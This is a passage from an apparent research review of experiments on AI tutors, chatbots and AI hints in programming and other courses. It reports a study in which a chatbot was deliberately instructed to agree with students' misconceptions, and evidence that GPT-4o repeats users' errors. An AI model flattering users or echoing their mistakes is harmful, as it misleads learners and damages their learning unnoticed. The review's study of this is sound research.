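Errors are also easier to notice when they are constant. A learner who finds a mistake in every comment soon stops trusting the comments, but an AI tutor that is wrong 7% of the time is much less likely to arouse suspicion. The trial therefore offers little reassurance about the tutors that students actually use. The group with errors in half of its feedback is closer to those students' situation, and the published summary lists no significant gain for it. With only about 63 learners in each group, however, that is weak evidence that occasional errors are worse than constant ones.

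### A chatbot designed to agree

A tutor can also mislead students by agreeing with their mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, one with an agreeable chatbot and the other with a chatbot that corrected misconceptions.

Each program had four planted faults. In one, the model was overfitting: it had learned the quirks of its training data too closely and did worse on new data. A student might think it was underfitting, or too simple, and ask how to fix that. A chatbot that agrees will help the student make the model more complex, which tends to make overfitting worse, while a corrective chatbot will explain that the model is actually overfitting.

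Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate step compared the student's message with the solutions and sent any misconception it found to the chatbot. The agreeable version had instructions to support the student's beliefs, while the other had no such instruction and usually corrected the misconceptions. The two did about equally well on a general computer science test, so the agreeable one was not simply a weaker model.

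Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to repair it with the chatbot's help. The researchers scored each student's program on new data, on a scale where the original faulty program scored 0% and a fully repaired one scored 100%. Students averaged 49.29% with the corrective chatbot and 4.78% with the agreeable one, and the agreeable chatbot's average was not significantly better than making no repairs.

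The difference is about 0.8 SD, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 24 students. The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 72 percentage points. Students had the chatbot throughout, so the difference is in how well they performed with its help.

Students brought similar misconceptions to the agreeable and corrective chatbots and relied on them about equally often, but the quality of the advice differed. Students spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one. One student asked about a problem that didn't exist, received code for it and spent several messages trying to get the code to run.

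Bo and colleagues had students rate 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot made students less confident in their wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one did not significantly change that confidence. The number of correct beliefs and students' confidence in beliefs that were already correct were similar for both chatbots, so the evidence of harm to learning is weaker than the repair scores suggest. The harm to beliefs also appeared much smaller among students who already used chatbots often.

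When interviewers asked whether the chatbots differed, 17 of the 24 students (71%) mentioned no difference in agreeableness. Twelve had noticed no difference, and the other five mentioned differences such as formatting or tone. Some blamed themselves for the poor results, saying they had asked the wrong questions. Students rated the chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, so a satisfaction survey would probably have missed the problem.

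Correction didn't always work either. One student was sure a model with only six input features couldn't be overfitting. The corrective chatbot explained that it was, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable.

The experiment measures what sycophancy does to students, not how common it is. The researchers designed one version of the chatbot to agree with students, and they encouraged students to tell it their theories. In pilot sessions, students who only asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both versions. An ordinary AI tutor would probably do less harm on average, because it agrees with only some mistakes and students don't always reveal what they believe.

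Some evidence, though not from a technical course, suggests that an ordinary model can repeat users' errors back to them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults with little chatbot experience ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, which had not been told to agree with them, and then submitted a final version. For each additional poor choice in a person's first list, GPT-4o's recommendations contained about 0.26 more poor choices. Final rankings were worse when GPT-4o repeated more of a person's errors.

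These are correlations, and Koyuturk and colleagues point out that the model may be reusing whatever is already in the conversation, without any tendency to please. Either way, a student who shows a tutor a wrong solution gets advice that contains some of the same mistakes.

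## Short experiments on learning with and without AI help

Correct help can also leave students knowing less if the AI does the work they would have learned from. In most experiments that test for this, students work with or without AI for an hour or less, then take an unaided test on the same day or within about a week.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had 59 computer science students at the University of New South Wales complete three short C programs in 30 minutes. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. The analysis covers 55 students, 29 with ChatGPT and 26 without. Automatic tests scored the programs. Students then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered the same ten again 48 hours later.

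| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Same quiz 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

ChatGPT users wrote better programs but remembered less about them. They scored 12 points lower on the first quiz (about 0.7 SD), and the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 3 to 21 points. The gap hardly changed over the next two days, so ChatGPT users seem to have learned less during the session rather than forgotten faster. But taking the first quiz was good practice and may have slowed forgetting in both groups.

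Students first had to recall a line of their own code. Straight after the session, 85% of the students without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users. Two days later, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with one of the 26 other students. We would expect people to remember less of code they did not write. Other questions covered general programming concepts, but nobody had to write a new program without AI, which would have been a better test of skill.

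Students without AI also spent longer on the programs, averaging 24 minutes compared with 16 for ChatGPT users. Three ChatGPT users finished the last and hardest task in under a minute. Bergh and colleagues therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT users remembered less because they thought less deeply or because they spent less time on the code. A teacher would want to know which, because a student who finishes early could use the time for another exercise.

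### Engineers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar gap among 52 people who could already program, most of them freelance or professional developers. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a download. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution.

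The assistant's users scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 SD) on a 27-point quiz taken without AI. (The paper reports this as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points.) They finished the task only about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference, so time on the task explains less of the gap in scores here than it might in the C programming experiment.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. The median participant met three errors without AI and one with it. One common mistake with Trio is to forget the word `await`:

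```
trio.sleep(1)         # does not wait
await trio.sleep(1)   # waits one second
```

With the first line, the program continues without pausing and Python prints a warning. Anyone who has to fix this learns what `await` does, which is the kind of idea the quiz covered. If an assistant writes the second line from the start, the learner doesn't get the chance to make the mistake. Shen and Tamkin think solving such errors helped the group without AI, but they didn't test this separately.

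The instructions may have encouraged shortcuts. The researchers asked participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee regardless of how much they learned. However, participants knew that a quiz would follow, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and described six ways of using the assistant:

| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
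|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

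The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, close to the average for the group without AI. Some participants typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer, but their quiz scores were no better.

### Experiments with better results

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI access helped. The 211 participants were students at Middlebury College in the United States. They were not taking a technical course, but each had up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. The others could use sources such as Google and Wikipedia, but not AI.

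Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without AI, and ten new ones about a week later. Students with AI access scored higher on both tests, by 6.7 percentage points on the first (where the others averaged 56.3%) and 5.1 points on the second (49.5%). Both differences equal 0.27 SD because scores varied less on the second test. About a third of the students with access never used the ChatGPT account, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

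About 5% of the students without AI access broke the rules on the first test, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among those with access. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this extra cheating could explain up to a third of the gain in scores on that test. They also found almost no gain among the quarter of students with the lowest grades, although this estimate is rough because the subgroup is small.

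The main positive result from a university technical course comes from physics, where Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of just listening to a lecture. Contractor and Reyes point out that such a comparison measures AI against another form of teaching. It does not show how an AI tutor affects students who would otherwise have practised alone. The physics tutor replaced a class, whereas ChatGPT replaced some of the students' own practice in the C programming experiment.

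*ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver, 2025), a small counterbalanced study from the University of Alabama, had mixed results. One section of a C course, with 14 students, used ChatGPT for an assignment on functions and then did one on structures without it. The other section, with 13 students, did the reverse.

ChatGPT cut the average time from 40 minutes to 8 on functions and from 32 minutes to 14 on structures. On the conceptual questions that followed, ChatGPT users did significantly better on structures. According to the abstract, they did worse on functions, but the difference was not significant in the paper's test.

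Although the sections swapped so that every student had a turn with ChatGPT, students had chosen their own sections, so the comparison wasn't random. The results for each topic still compare one section with the other. If the second section was stronger, ChatGPT would appear to help with structures even if it did nothing. The code quality results are also inconsistent. According to the text, ChatGPT users wrote better programs for the structures assignment, but in the table they have lower scores in four of five categories. The study is therefore weak evidence either for or against AI help.

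### Why styles of use are hard to compare

The six styles in the Trio experiment seem to show that students should ask for explanations and write the code themselves. Contractor and Reyes found a somewhat similar split, with about half of their AI users mainly asking for explanations and about a third mainly having the AI do the work. Students who had the AI do the work wrote essays that were 0.54 SD better than those of students without AI, but only 0.02 SD better a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. On the second knowledge test, students who asked for explanations scored 0.29 SD higher than students without AI, and those who had the AI do the work scored 0.19 SD higher. These estimates are too imprecise to show that one style was better for the test.

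Researchers randomly assigned access to AI in these experiments, but participants chose how to use it, so prior knowledge could explain why some styles of use went with higher scores. Suppose ten engineers already understand this kind of programming from another library and would score 70% on the quiz, while ten others don't and would score 35%, however either group used the AI. The first ten ask about concepts because they know what to ask, while the others have the AI write everything. Those who asked about concepts then score 35 points higher, even though their style of use made no difference.

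The four people who kept asking the AI to check or fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest. They may have learned little because they relied on the AI, or they may have relied on it because they were confused. The groups are also tiny, and the score of 86% comes from only two people. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect.

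Larger samples do not solve the problem of participants choosing how to use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants found scores about 0.42 SD lower after AI help. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints, but they too had chosen what to ask for. Fan notes that none of the experiments in the review randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves. Researchers can randomise which tool people use, but even a tool that gives only hints can't ensure that people think about them.

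### Assigning the kind of help at random

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), the study usually cited for this comparison, describes an experiment with about 1,000 school students in Turkey. According to the news site PsyPost, the experiment ran in about fifty high-school mathematics classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full solutions, and a third with only textbooks and notes. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

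Fan gives the results relative to the textbook group. Students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. If the textbook group had averaged 30 out of 100 on both, the averages would be:

| | Practice with the tool | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 30 | 30 |
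| Open chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 68 | about 30 |

Bastani and colleagues describe the open chatbot as a crutch that students leaned on during practice. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but students who received them scored more than twice as high in practice and still did no better in the exam. Unlike the open chatbot, the hint-giving version withheld solutions and drew on teachers' material, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered more.

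Asking an ordinary chatbot for hints may not have the same effect. One student in the C programming experiment told ChatGPT to reply only with questions or hints. The conversation repeated itself without progress, and the student ran out of time before the third program.

*AI Cosmos* (2026), from a Tsinghua University team testing its own system of that name, compared three kinds of AI help in competitive programming, where contestants write programs to solve algorithm puzzles and automatic tests check them. One group used an ordinary chatbot that could give full solutions. A second used an "AI teacher" based on the same model but unable to give full solutions. The third used AI Cosmos, which had the same restriction and added a workspace where students could write, run and debug code. Of 140 recruits, 54 completed the experiment, 17 to 19 in each group. A week after two training sessions,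 they took a contest-style test with two new problems.

| | Average test score | Problems solved with the right algorithm (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cosmos | 68 | 1.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62 | 0.76 |
| AI teacher | 50 | 0.50 |

The differences in test scores could easily be due to chance. The second column comes from two experts who read the programs without knowing which group had written them and looked for any that passed some tests without really using the algorithm, for example by trying every possibility. On this measure, AI Cosmos did significantly better than the AI teacher.

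The AI teacher came last, which suggests that withholding solutions may not be enough by itself, although the groups were too small to settle it. Students may also need a way to try out their ideas. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any of the three systems was better than practising alone. The high dropout rate could also have skewed the results, because a group's average rises if its weaker students leave.

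### What separates gains from losses

Four of the experiments randomised access to AI and included a group without it:

| Experiment | What students without AI did | Time spent | Later test | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergh and colleagues | wrote the same programs, with Google | a third less with AI | recall of the tasks and code | −0.71 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | did the same Trio tasks, with web search | about equal | debugging, reading code and concepts | −0.74 SD |
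| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | practised with textbooks and notes | same class sessions | mathematics exam | −0.19 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | read and wrote an essay, with web search | equal | multiple-choice questions on the topic | +0.27 SD |

Much of the difference probably comes from which work the AI took over. In the two programming experiments, the AI could write the code, and the quiz was about that code or the library it used. Contractor and Reyes tested students on facts and ideas about their topic. Their AI users spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which prepared them better for such a test.

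The idea that students lose whatever practice the AI takes over doesn't explain all the results. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had used AI wrote better unaided essays a week later than the other students did, scoring 0.30 SD higher on clarity and 0.26 SD higher on relevance. Incentives may also have mattered. Contractor and Reyes entered students in a prize draw with one ticket for every correct answer and told them to study as they would for a college assignment, while Shen and Tamkin asked participants to work quickly.

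Whether students get help before or after attempting a problem could also matter, because trying first shows them what they don't understand. In the C programming experiment, 15 ChatGPT users pasted in the task and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues did not compare the two groups' quiz scores, and students had again chosen how to use ChatGPT.

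The nearest randomised test comes from economics. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a blog post, summarises an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke with 334 university students. Some could use an AI tutor at once, and others only after ten minutes with the textbook. Overall, AI access raised test scores by 0.23 SD, and according to the post's title, unrestricted access improved learning. That counts against a rule that help must always come late, but the students who had to wait were given time to read, which is different from attempting a problem first.

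The losses of about 0.7 SD are probably larger than a lecturer would see in an exam. Both come from small samples and from quizzes that the researchers wrote to match the task, which tends to enlarge effects. In the much larger school experiment, the loss on the exam was 0.19 SD. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and calculated an average effect of +0.18 SD. That average combines open chatbots with carefully designed tutors and covers many subjects, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool.

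### Beyond the first week

A single session can't show how students adapt. A student who pastes in AI answers for the first assignment might stop after a bad midterm, or might fall further behind each week because later topics build on earlier ones. Finding out which happens requires studies that follow a course for a whole term.

Tests after a long delay are also rare. Fan cites one by Barcaui (2025), in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. This makes it harder to assume that losses fade within weeks. However, the gains that Contractor and Reyes found had largely survived a week later, so it is uncertain whether the lasting effect is a gain or a loss.

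All of these experiments used chat assistants, which students have to ask for help. A coding agent can edit files and run programs with much less input. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause larger losses, partly because writing a question makes people think about the problem. Some of their participants reread the instructions and reworded a question several times before sending it.

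## Classroom studies of AI hints on programming assignments

Many programming courses already run automatic tests on every submission, so adding an AI hint to each failure takes little extra work. Researchers can then study hundreds of students over weeks of ordinary coursework, rather than a few dozen in one afternoon. They mostly measure assisted performance, meaning whether a student's program eventually passes the tests, and how many submissions and how much time that takes.

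### Hints, test cases or neither

Heickal and Lan built a public dataset called PROGFEED from the introductory Python course they studied in autumn 2025. Of the 365 students enrolled, 215 agreed to share their data and submitted at least one program. They made 6,693 submissions to 43 problems in 17 labs.

When a submission failed, the system showed the student one of three responses at random: a short hint in ordinary language, a test case meant to make the program fail, or only the usual pass and fail results. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that Heickal and Lan chose to keep costs down, wrote the hints and test cases.

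A test case written by an AI can miss the student's bug or give the wrong expected answer. Suppose a program should count marks of 50 or more, but the student has written `>` instead of `>=`. The marks 40, 50 and 70 make a valid test because the program returns 1 when the right answer is 2. The marks 40, 60 and 70 miss the bug because the program correctly returns 2. If the AI says the answer for 40, 50 and 70 is 3, the student will look for a bug that doesn't exist. In PROGFEED, 66% of the test cases were valid, 10% missed the bug, and 24% failed the reference solution as well as the student's program.

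The hints seem to have been better. GPT-4.1 labelled 92.5% of the sampled hints helpful, 5.4% vague and 2% incorrect. The true share of incorrect hints could well be higher, since most models used as judges miss more than half of wrong comments.

Neither AI hints nor AI test cases made much difference to the next submission. It passed more tests than the previous one in 34.5% of cases after a hint, 32.7% after a test case and 31.4% with no AI feedback. These differences could easily be due to chance (P = 0.50).

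Over repeated attempts, though, the odds of solving the problem were about 2.33 times as high for students with hints as for students without AI feedback (P = 0.004). Test cases showed no clear benefit, and even valid ones were not associated with fewer further submissions. Heickal and Lan think beginners often lack the debugging skills to trace a failing example back to the bug, and they suggest adding an explanation to each test case.

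### What an odds ratio of 2.33 means

Heickal and Lan write that students with hints were more than twice as likely to reach a correct program. This is a misreading, because the ratio applies to the odds and not to the chance itself. If 80% of students solve a problem without hints, the calculation is:

odds without hints = 0.80 / 0.20 = 4

odds with hints = 4 × 2.33 = 9.32

chance with hints = 9.32 / (1 + 9.32) ≈ 0.90

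With an odds ratio of 2.33, success therefore rises from 80% to about 90%. The same ratio would raise a success rate of 50% to 70%, and one of 95% to 98%. It would come close to doubling the rate only if success were rare.

A rise from 80% to 90% would still be valuable, since it would halve the number of students who never finish. But the 80% is only an illustration, because the paper does not give the success rate without AI feedback. The estimate is also imprecise, since the published P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 4.1 for the odds ratio. With the same 80% base, that means a success rate between 84% and 94%.

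Another of Heickal and Lan's results suggests a smaller benefit. Students with hints were about 9% more likely to succeed on any given attempt, so a 30% chance would become roughly 33%. If that were the whole effect and students kept trying for as long as before, success would rise from 80% to only about 83%. Greater persistence doesn't easily explain the rest, because students with hints averaged slightly fewer submissions per problem (1.66 versus 1.75).

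Some of the gap may come from which students received hints. Suppose each failure has a one-in-three chance of triggering a hint. A student who fails once and gives up has a one-in-three chance of having seen a hint, while a student who fails four times before succeeding has an 80% chance. Students who kept trying would be more likely to have seen a hint, so students who saw hints would finish more often even if the hints were useless. How much this matters in PROGFEED depends on whether students kept the same kind of feedback throughout a lab, which the paper leaves unclear. Heickal and Lan describe all their results as associations, because students got AI feedback only after failing.

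### Three hint formats at Aalto University

*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for hints written by GPT-4o in an online web development course in Finland. In one case, a student's server code compared the type of a request with the word PEEK but left out the quotation marks. A single-issue hint told the student to add them and explained why. A diagnostic hint would have described the fault and left the student to find the fix.

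The system chose a format at random for each student on each assignment. The analysis covers 3,153 student–assignment pairs from 223 students, all of which ended in a correct solution within 30 minutes of the first submission. The table compares each format with the ordinary error messages and test results:

| Format | Content | Reduction in time | Reduction in submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | up to three faults, each with a fix and a reason | 11% | 16% |
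| Single-issue | one fault, with a fix and a reason | 19% | 9% |
| Diagnostic | up to three faults, without fixes | 18% | 18% |

The percentages in the table come from converting the published coefficients, which describe changes in the logarithm of time or of the number of submissions. For single-issue hints the coefficient for time is −0.214, and

e^(−0.214) ≈ 0.81

so these students took about 81% as long, or 19% less time. A repair that takes ten minutes without a hint would take about eight with one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 28% less time, and the intervals for the three formats overlap so much that none is a clear winner on speed. The clock starts at the first submission, so the saving applies to fixing a program and not to writing it.

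Hints could hardly have raised the success rate, because students solved between 98% and 99% of assignments in every group, including the one without hints. The time saving probably did not come from excluding slow solutions, since this removed a similar share of solved pairs (5% to 6%) from each group.

The comparison with the group without hints is less reliable than the comparison between formats. Mihaylova and colleagues randomised only some of the users, and the group without hints has nearly twice as many pairs as any other, so it may include students who could never have received a hint.

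The researchers had designed single-issue hints for beginners, who might be overwhelmed by several faults at once. But these hints cut submissions by about 20% for students with more than three years of programming experience, and by less than 5% for the rest. The experienced group had only 38 students, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a course on it.

### Material newer than the model

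One part of the Aalto course taught web technologies that came out after GPT-4o's training data ended, while another covered older ones. Hints that included a fix saved much less time on the newer material:

| Format | Time saved on newer material | Time saved on older material |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 21% |
| Single-issue | 9% | 31% |
| Diagnostic | 19% | 16% |

The difference is statistically significant only for single-issue hints. Mihaylova and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o could still identify faults in the newer code but recommended fixes from an older version of the technology. A diagnostic hint avoids this problem because it doesn't recommend a fix. The age of the material may not be the only cause, because the two parts also taught different skills. The newer part covered code that runs in the browser, and the older part covered code that runs on the server.

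Students' complaints support this explanation. Students could vote on each hint but rarely did, and 31 of the 45 votes were negative. The researchers read the hints with negative votes and found that 12 suggested a fix for an older version of the technology. Another 12 criticised code that followed the course's own examples. In seven, GPT-4o reported no errors although the tests were failing, and in four it named the wrong fault and missed the real one. Three hints were correct, and the students used them in their final solutions.

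Grounding the model in course materials would be the obvious remedy for the first two kinds of mistake, because its input would then include the current version and the examples. Mihaylova and colleagues recommend trying this but did not test it. A newer model would be trained on more recent technologies, but the same problem would return whenever a course adopted something newer than the training data.

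### The follow-up with three newer models

Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, report on three further rounds of hints in a web development course at Aalto. Each round used a different model:

| Period | Model | Who could get hints | Formats followed by more correct resubmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2025 | o3-mini | students chosen at random | single-issue and diagnostic |
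| January–May 2026 | GPT-5-mini | students who opted in | single-issue |
| From 31 May to June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | students who opted in | diagnostic |

The last column shows where there was clear evidence that students were more likely to pass on their next submission after a first failure. In the first period, the odds of passing were about 1.3 times as high after a single-issue hint and 1.5 times as high after a diagnostic one. These increases would raise a 50% pass rate to about 56% and 60%.

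Other results were less consistent. Among problems that students solved within 30 minutes, both hint formats were associated with fewer submissions in the first two periods. Both were also associated with faster solutions in the first period, but diagnostic hints were associated with slower ones in the second. Across 15,087 student–exercise pairs, none of the three periods showed a clear difference in whether students eventually solved the problem. Nearly everyone succeeded anyway, so hints may have had more room to raise the success rate in PROGFEED.

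The table can't show whether GPT-5.5 gives better hints than o3-mini. The students, the prompts and the rules for getting hints all changed along with the model, and the last period was short.

Students did worse after longer hints. For every additional 205 characters, or roughly two sentences, the odds of passing on the next submission fell by about half, so a 50% chance of passing would drop to about 32%. Students also needed about 21% more submissions to solve the problem and took about 25% longer to resubmit. Reading difficulty, measured by sentence length and syllables per word, had no clear relation to whether students passed.

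Cutting every hint to one sentence wouldn't necessarily help. A program with three serious faults gets a longer hint than one with a single missing bracket, and the student who wrote it is less likely to pass next time whatever the hint contains. Mihaylova and colleagues therefore propose an experiment that limits the length of hints at random. They also want to test letting students choose a format, but warn that students may not choose what helps them most. They cite an experiment by Santos and colleagues in which programmers preferred GPT-4o's standard explanations even though they fixed errors faster with explanations from a specially trained version.

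### Lower success on the final project

The Aalto students also built a larger application in steps spread over the course. Almost none of these steps came with AI hints, so the project is a rough test of how students manage without hints after receiving them. The analysis covers students who were active throughout the course in the second period, when hints were optional. It compares project steps that a student began after receiving a hint on an ordinary exercise in the same part of the course with steps that didn't follow such a hint.

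Students solved 95.6% of the steps that followed a hint and 98.1% of the others. The difference is small but statistically clear, and the share of unsolved steps was more than twice as high after hints (4.4% compared with 1.9%). Among solved steps, the number of submissions and the time taken did not clearly differ between the two groups.

The students who received hints differed from the others before they got any, so Mihaylova and colleagues do not conclude that hints made students dependent. Students who have opted in see a hint only after a failed attempt at an exercise, so those who struggle see several, and they will probably find the project harder too. Students who opt in may also be less confident or keener to get help.

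Another comparison in the study supports this explanation. On project steps they began before their first hint, students who received hints already needed more submissions than students who never did (a median of 1.5 versus 1). Among the 53 students who began steps both before and after their first hint, neither submissions nor time changed significantly.

This is still not proof, because the comparison measures how quickly students solved a step, not whether they solved it, and students may have finished some of the earlier steps after their first hint. On ordinary exercises, the trend was favourable. After their first hint, 56% of students needed fewer submissions than before and 15% needed more, while students who never received hints tended to get slower as the course went on. But the first hint could come early or late, and the researchers split the other students' work at its midpoint,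 so the two groups' exercises may have differed in difficulty.

Random assignment avoids the problem of opting in, as in the first Aalto study. The comparison also has to start with students who have all just failed the same exercise for the first time, and count everyone who then gives up. Otherwise hints can look harmful because struggling students receive more of them, or helpful because persistent students do.

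### Experiments that switched the hints off

Even better random assignment would not show whether students learn from the hints. PROGFEED could help answer this. Between labs, students could do optional exercises without AI feedback, and each set tested them on the previous lab. Heickal and Lan released the results but did not report whether students did better on these exercises after receiving hints.

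The earliest experiments with AI programming hints also gave students some tasks without them. In *Large Language Models (GPT) for automating feedback on programming assignments*, Pankiewicz and Baker (2023) report randomly assigning 132 students in an object-oriented C# course at the Warsaw University of Life Sciences to practise with or without hints from GPT-3.5. Of these students, 93 submitted at least one program. The hint group received hints on 38 tasks but not on eight harder ones that drew on the same ideas.

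While hints were available, the median student in the hint group looked up test details after 32% of failures, compared with 71% in the other group. On the eight tasks without hints, the hint group did worse over the first six attempts but about as well from the seventh onward. Pankiewicz and Baker suspect that students had come to rely on the hints but adapted fairly quickly. On these tasks, the hint group also went back to reading the test results about as often as the other group.

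The same students took about six minutes less per task once the hints were gone, which Pankiewicz and Baker see as a sign of learning. However, the comparison includes only tasks that students solved, so the hint group would look faster if its weaker students gave up.

Pankiewicz and Baker's next study, *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (2024), had more encouraging results. Students received GPT-4 hints explaining compiler errors, such as a missing semicolon, in the first half of each course module but not in the harder second half. Among beginners, the hint group later had lower rates of five of the six most common errors. The exception was a data type conversion error, which takes more understanding to fix than a missing bracket. But only 61 of the 97 beginners submitted anything, and the study did not test whether the differences in error rates could be due to chance.

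*Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller benefits in a broader analysis, which covered 257 students in a trial of the same design, including those who had programmed before. With hints, students finished with slightly higher scores and were less likely to submit seven or more times without success. Nearly all the benefits disappeared once the hints stopped, though students who had received them were not clearly worse off and were less likely to take unusually long on difficult tasks.

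Zhou and colleagues note that compiler errors appeared in fewer than 10% of submissions, so students had few chances to learn from the hints. The practice tasks were also optional. These results therefore provide little evidence about hints on faulty logic, which PROGFEED and the Aalto studies also covered.

In a 2025 trial, Pankiewicz and Baker went on to give students a separate test without AI. As Chen, Haldar and colleagues summarise it, the trial randomly assigned 248 students to receive either GPT-4o's explanations of compiler errors or only the standard feedback. The final test came two months after the first. Students who had practised with the explanations finished it in 27 minutes on average, compared with 33 for the others, but their scores were not significantly different. A separate test is better evidence of learning than a pass on a hinted assignment, though students seem to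 have become faster at fixing errors without becoming able to solve more problems.

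## Trials lasting a whole term

Over a whole term, an AI tutor can change how students study as well as how they do individual exercises. They may read less of the course material or ask the instructor fewer questions, but they also have time to learn when the tutor is worth using. Two research teams published term-long university trials in autumn 2026, with conflicting results. At the University of Maryland, grades were lower in sections with an AI tutor. At 19 other universities, scores on exams taken without AI rose after instructors built AI tools for their own courses.

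### A standard assistant at Maryland

The University of Maryland developed a chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the provost asked Jing Liu, who directs an education research centre at the university, to test it (Barshay, *Same researcher, opposite results*, 2026). The provost also co-wrote the paper on the test, which reported a bad result for the university's own product.

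*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors through the autumn 2025 semester. The courses covered science and engineering, social sciences, humanities and education. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly assigned them within each group. Fifteen instructors added an AI assistant to their course pages and 15 taught without it.

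The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could draw on course materials that instructors chose, which could include lecture recordings. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer. Only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of the term, according to a passage of the paper that Bartanen, an education professor, quotes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026).

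Among sections of the same course, the differences were:

| Outcome | Effect of having the assistant |
|---|---|
| Final course grade | −0.37 SD |
| Views of course pages | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course platform | −0.51 SD |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 SD |

A fall of 0.37 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The online activities included discussions, quizzes and assignment submissions, so students asking the chatbot for deadlines instead of looking them up cannot fully explain the fall in participation. The assistant did not improve homework scores either.

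The evidence is weaker across all 30 instructors. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a revised version of the paper, reports an overall fall in grades of 0.29 SD (0.27 SD in the earlier version), with a P-value below 0.10. The usual threshold is 0.05, so a 95% confidence interval for this estimate probably includes zero.

First-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, had estimated grade losses more than twice as large as other students'. This is worrying because a university might buy a tutor partly to help such students. But Liu and colleagues found little other evidence that the effects differed between groups, and a difference between two subgroups is harder to estimate than an average effect.

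Students made 3,460 requests, and 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11.3% concerned practice and test preparation. Only 0.7%, or about 24 requests in the whole term, were for feedback on the student's own work, so the trial provides almost no evidence about AI feedback.

### Too few users to explain the fall

About 15% of the students who had access used the assistant at least once, and about 40% of those users had only one session. Bartanen notes that one or two STEM courses accounted for most of the use and most courses had almost none. Low use is common with educational software, and Barshay mentions a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such tools as directed.

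With so few users, the assistant's answers can hardly have caused the whole fall in grades. If the other 85% were unaffected, each user would have to lose:

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A loss of that size would take an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. The same calculation for participation gives a fall of 6 SD per user, which isn't credible. (The 15% covers all the courses, so the share may have been somewhat different in sections of the same course.)

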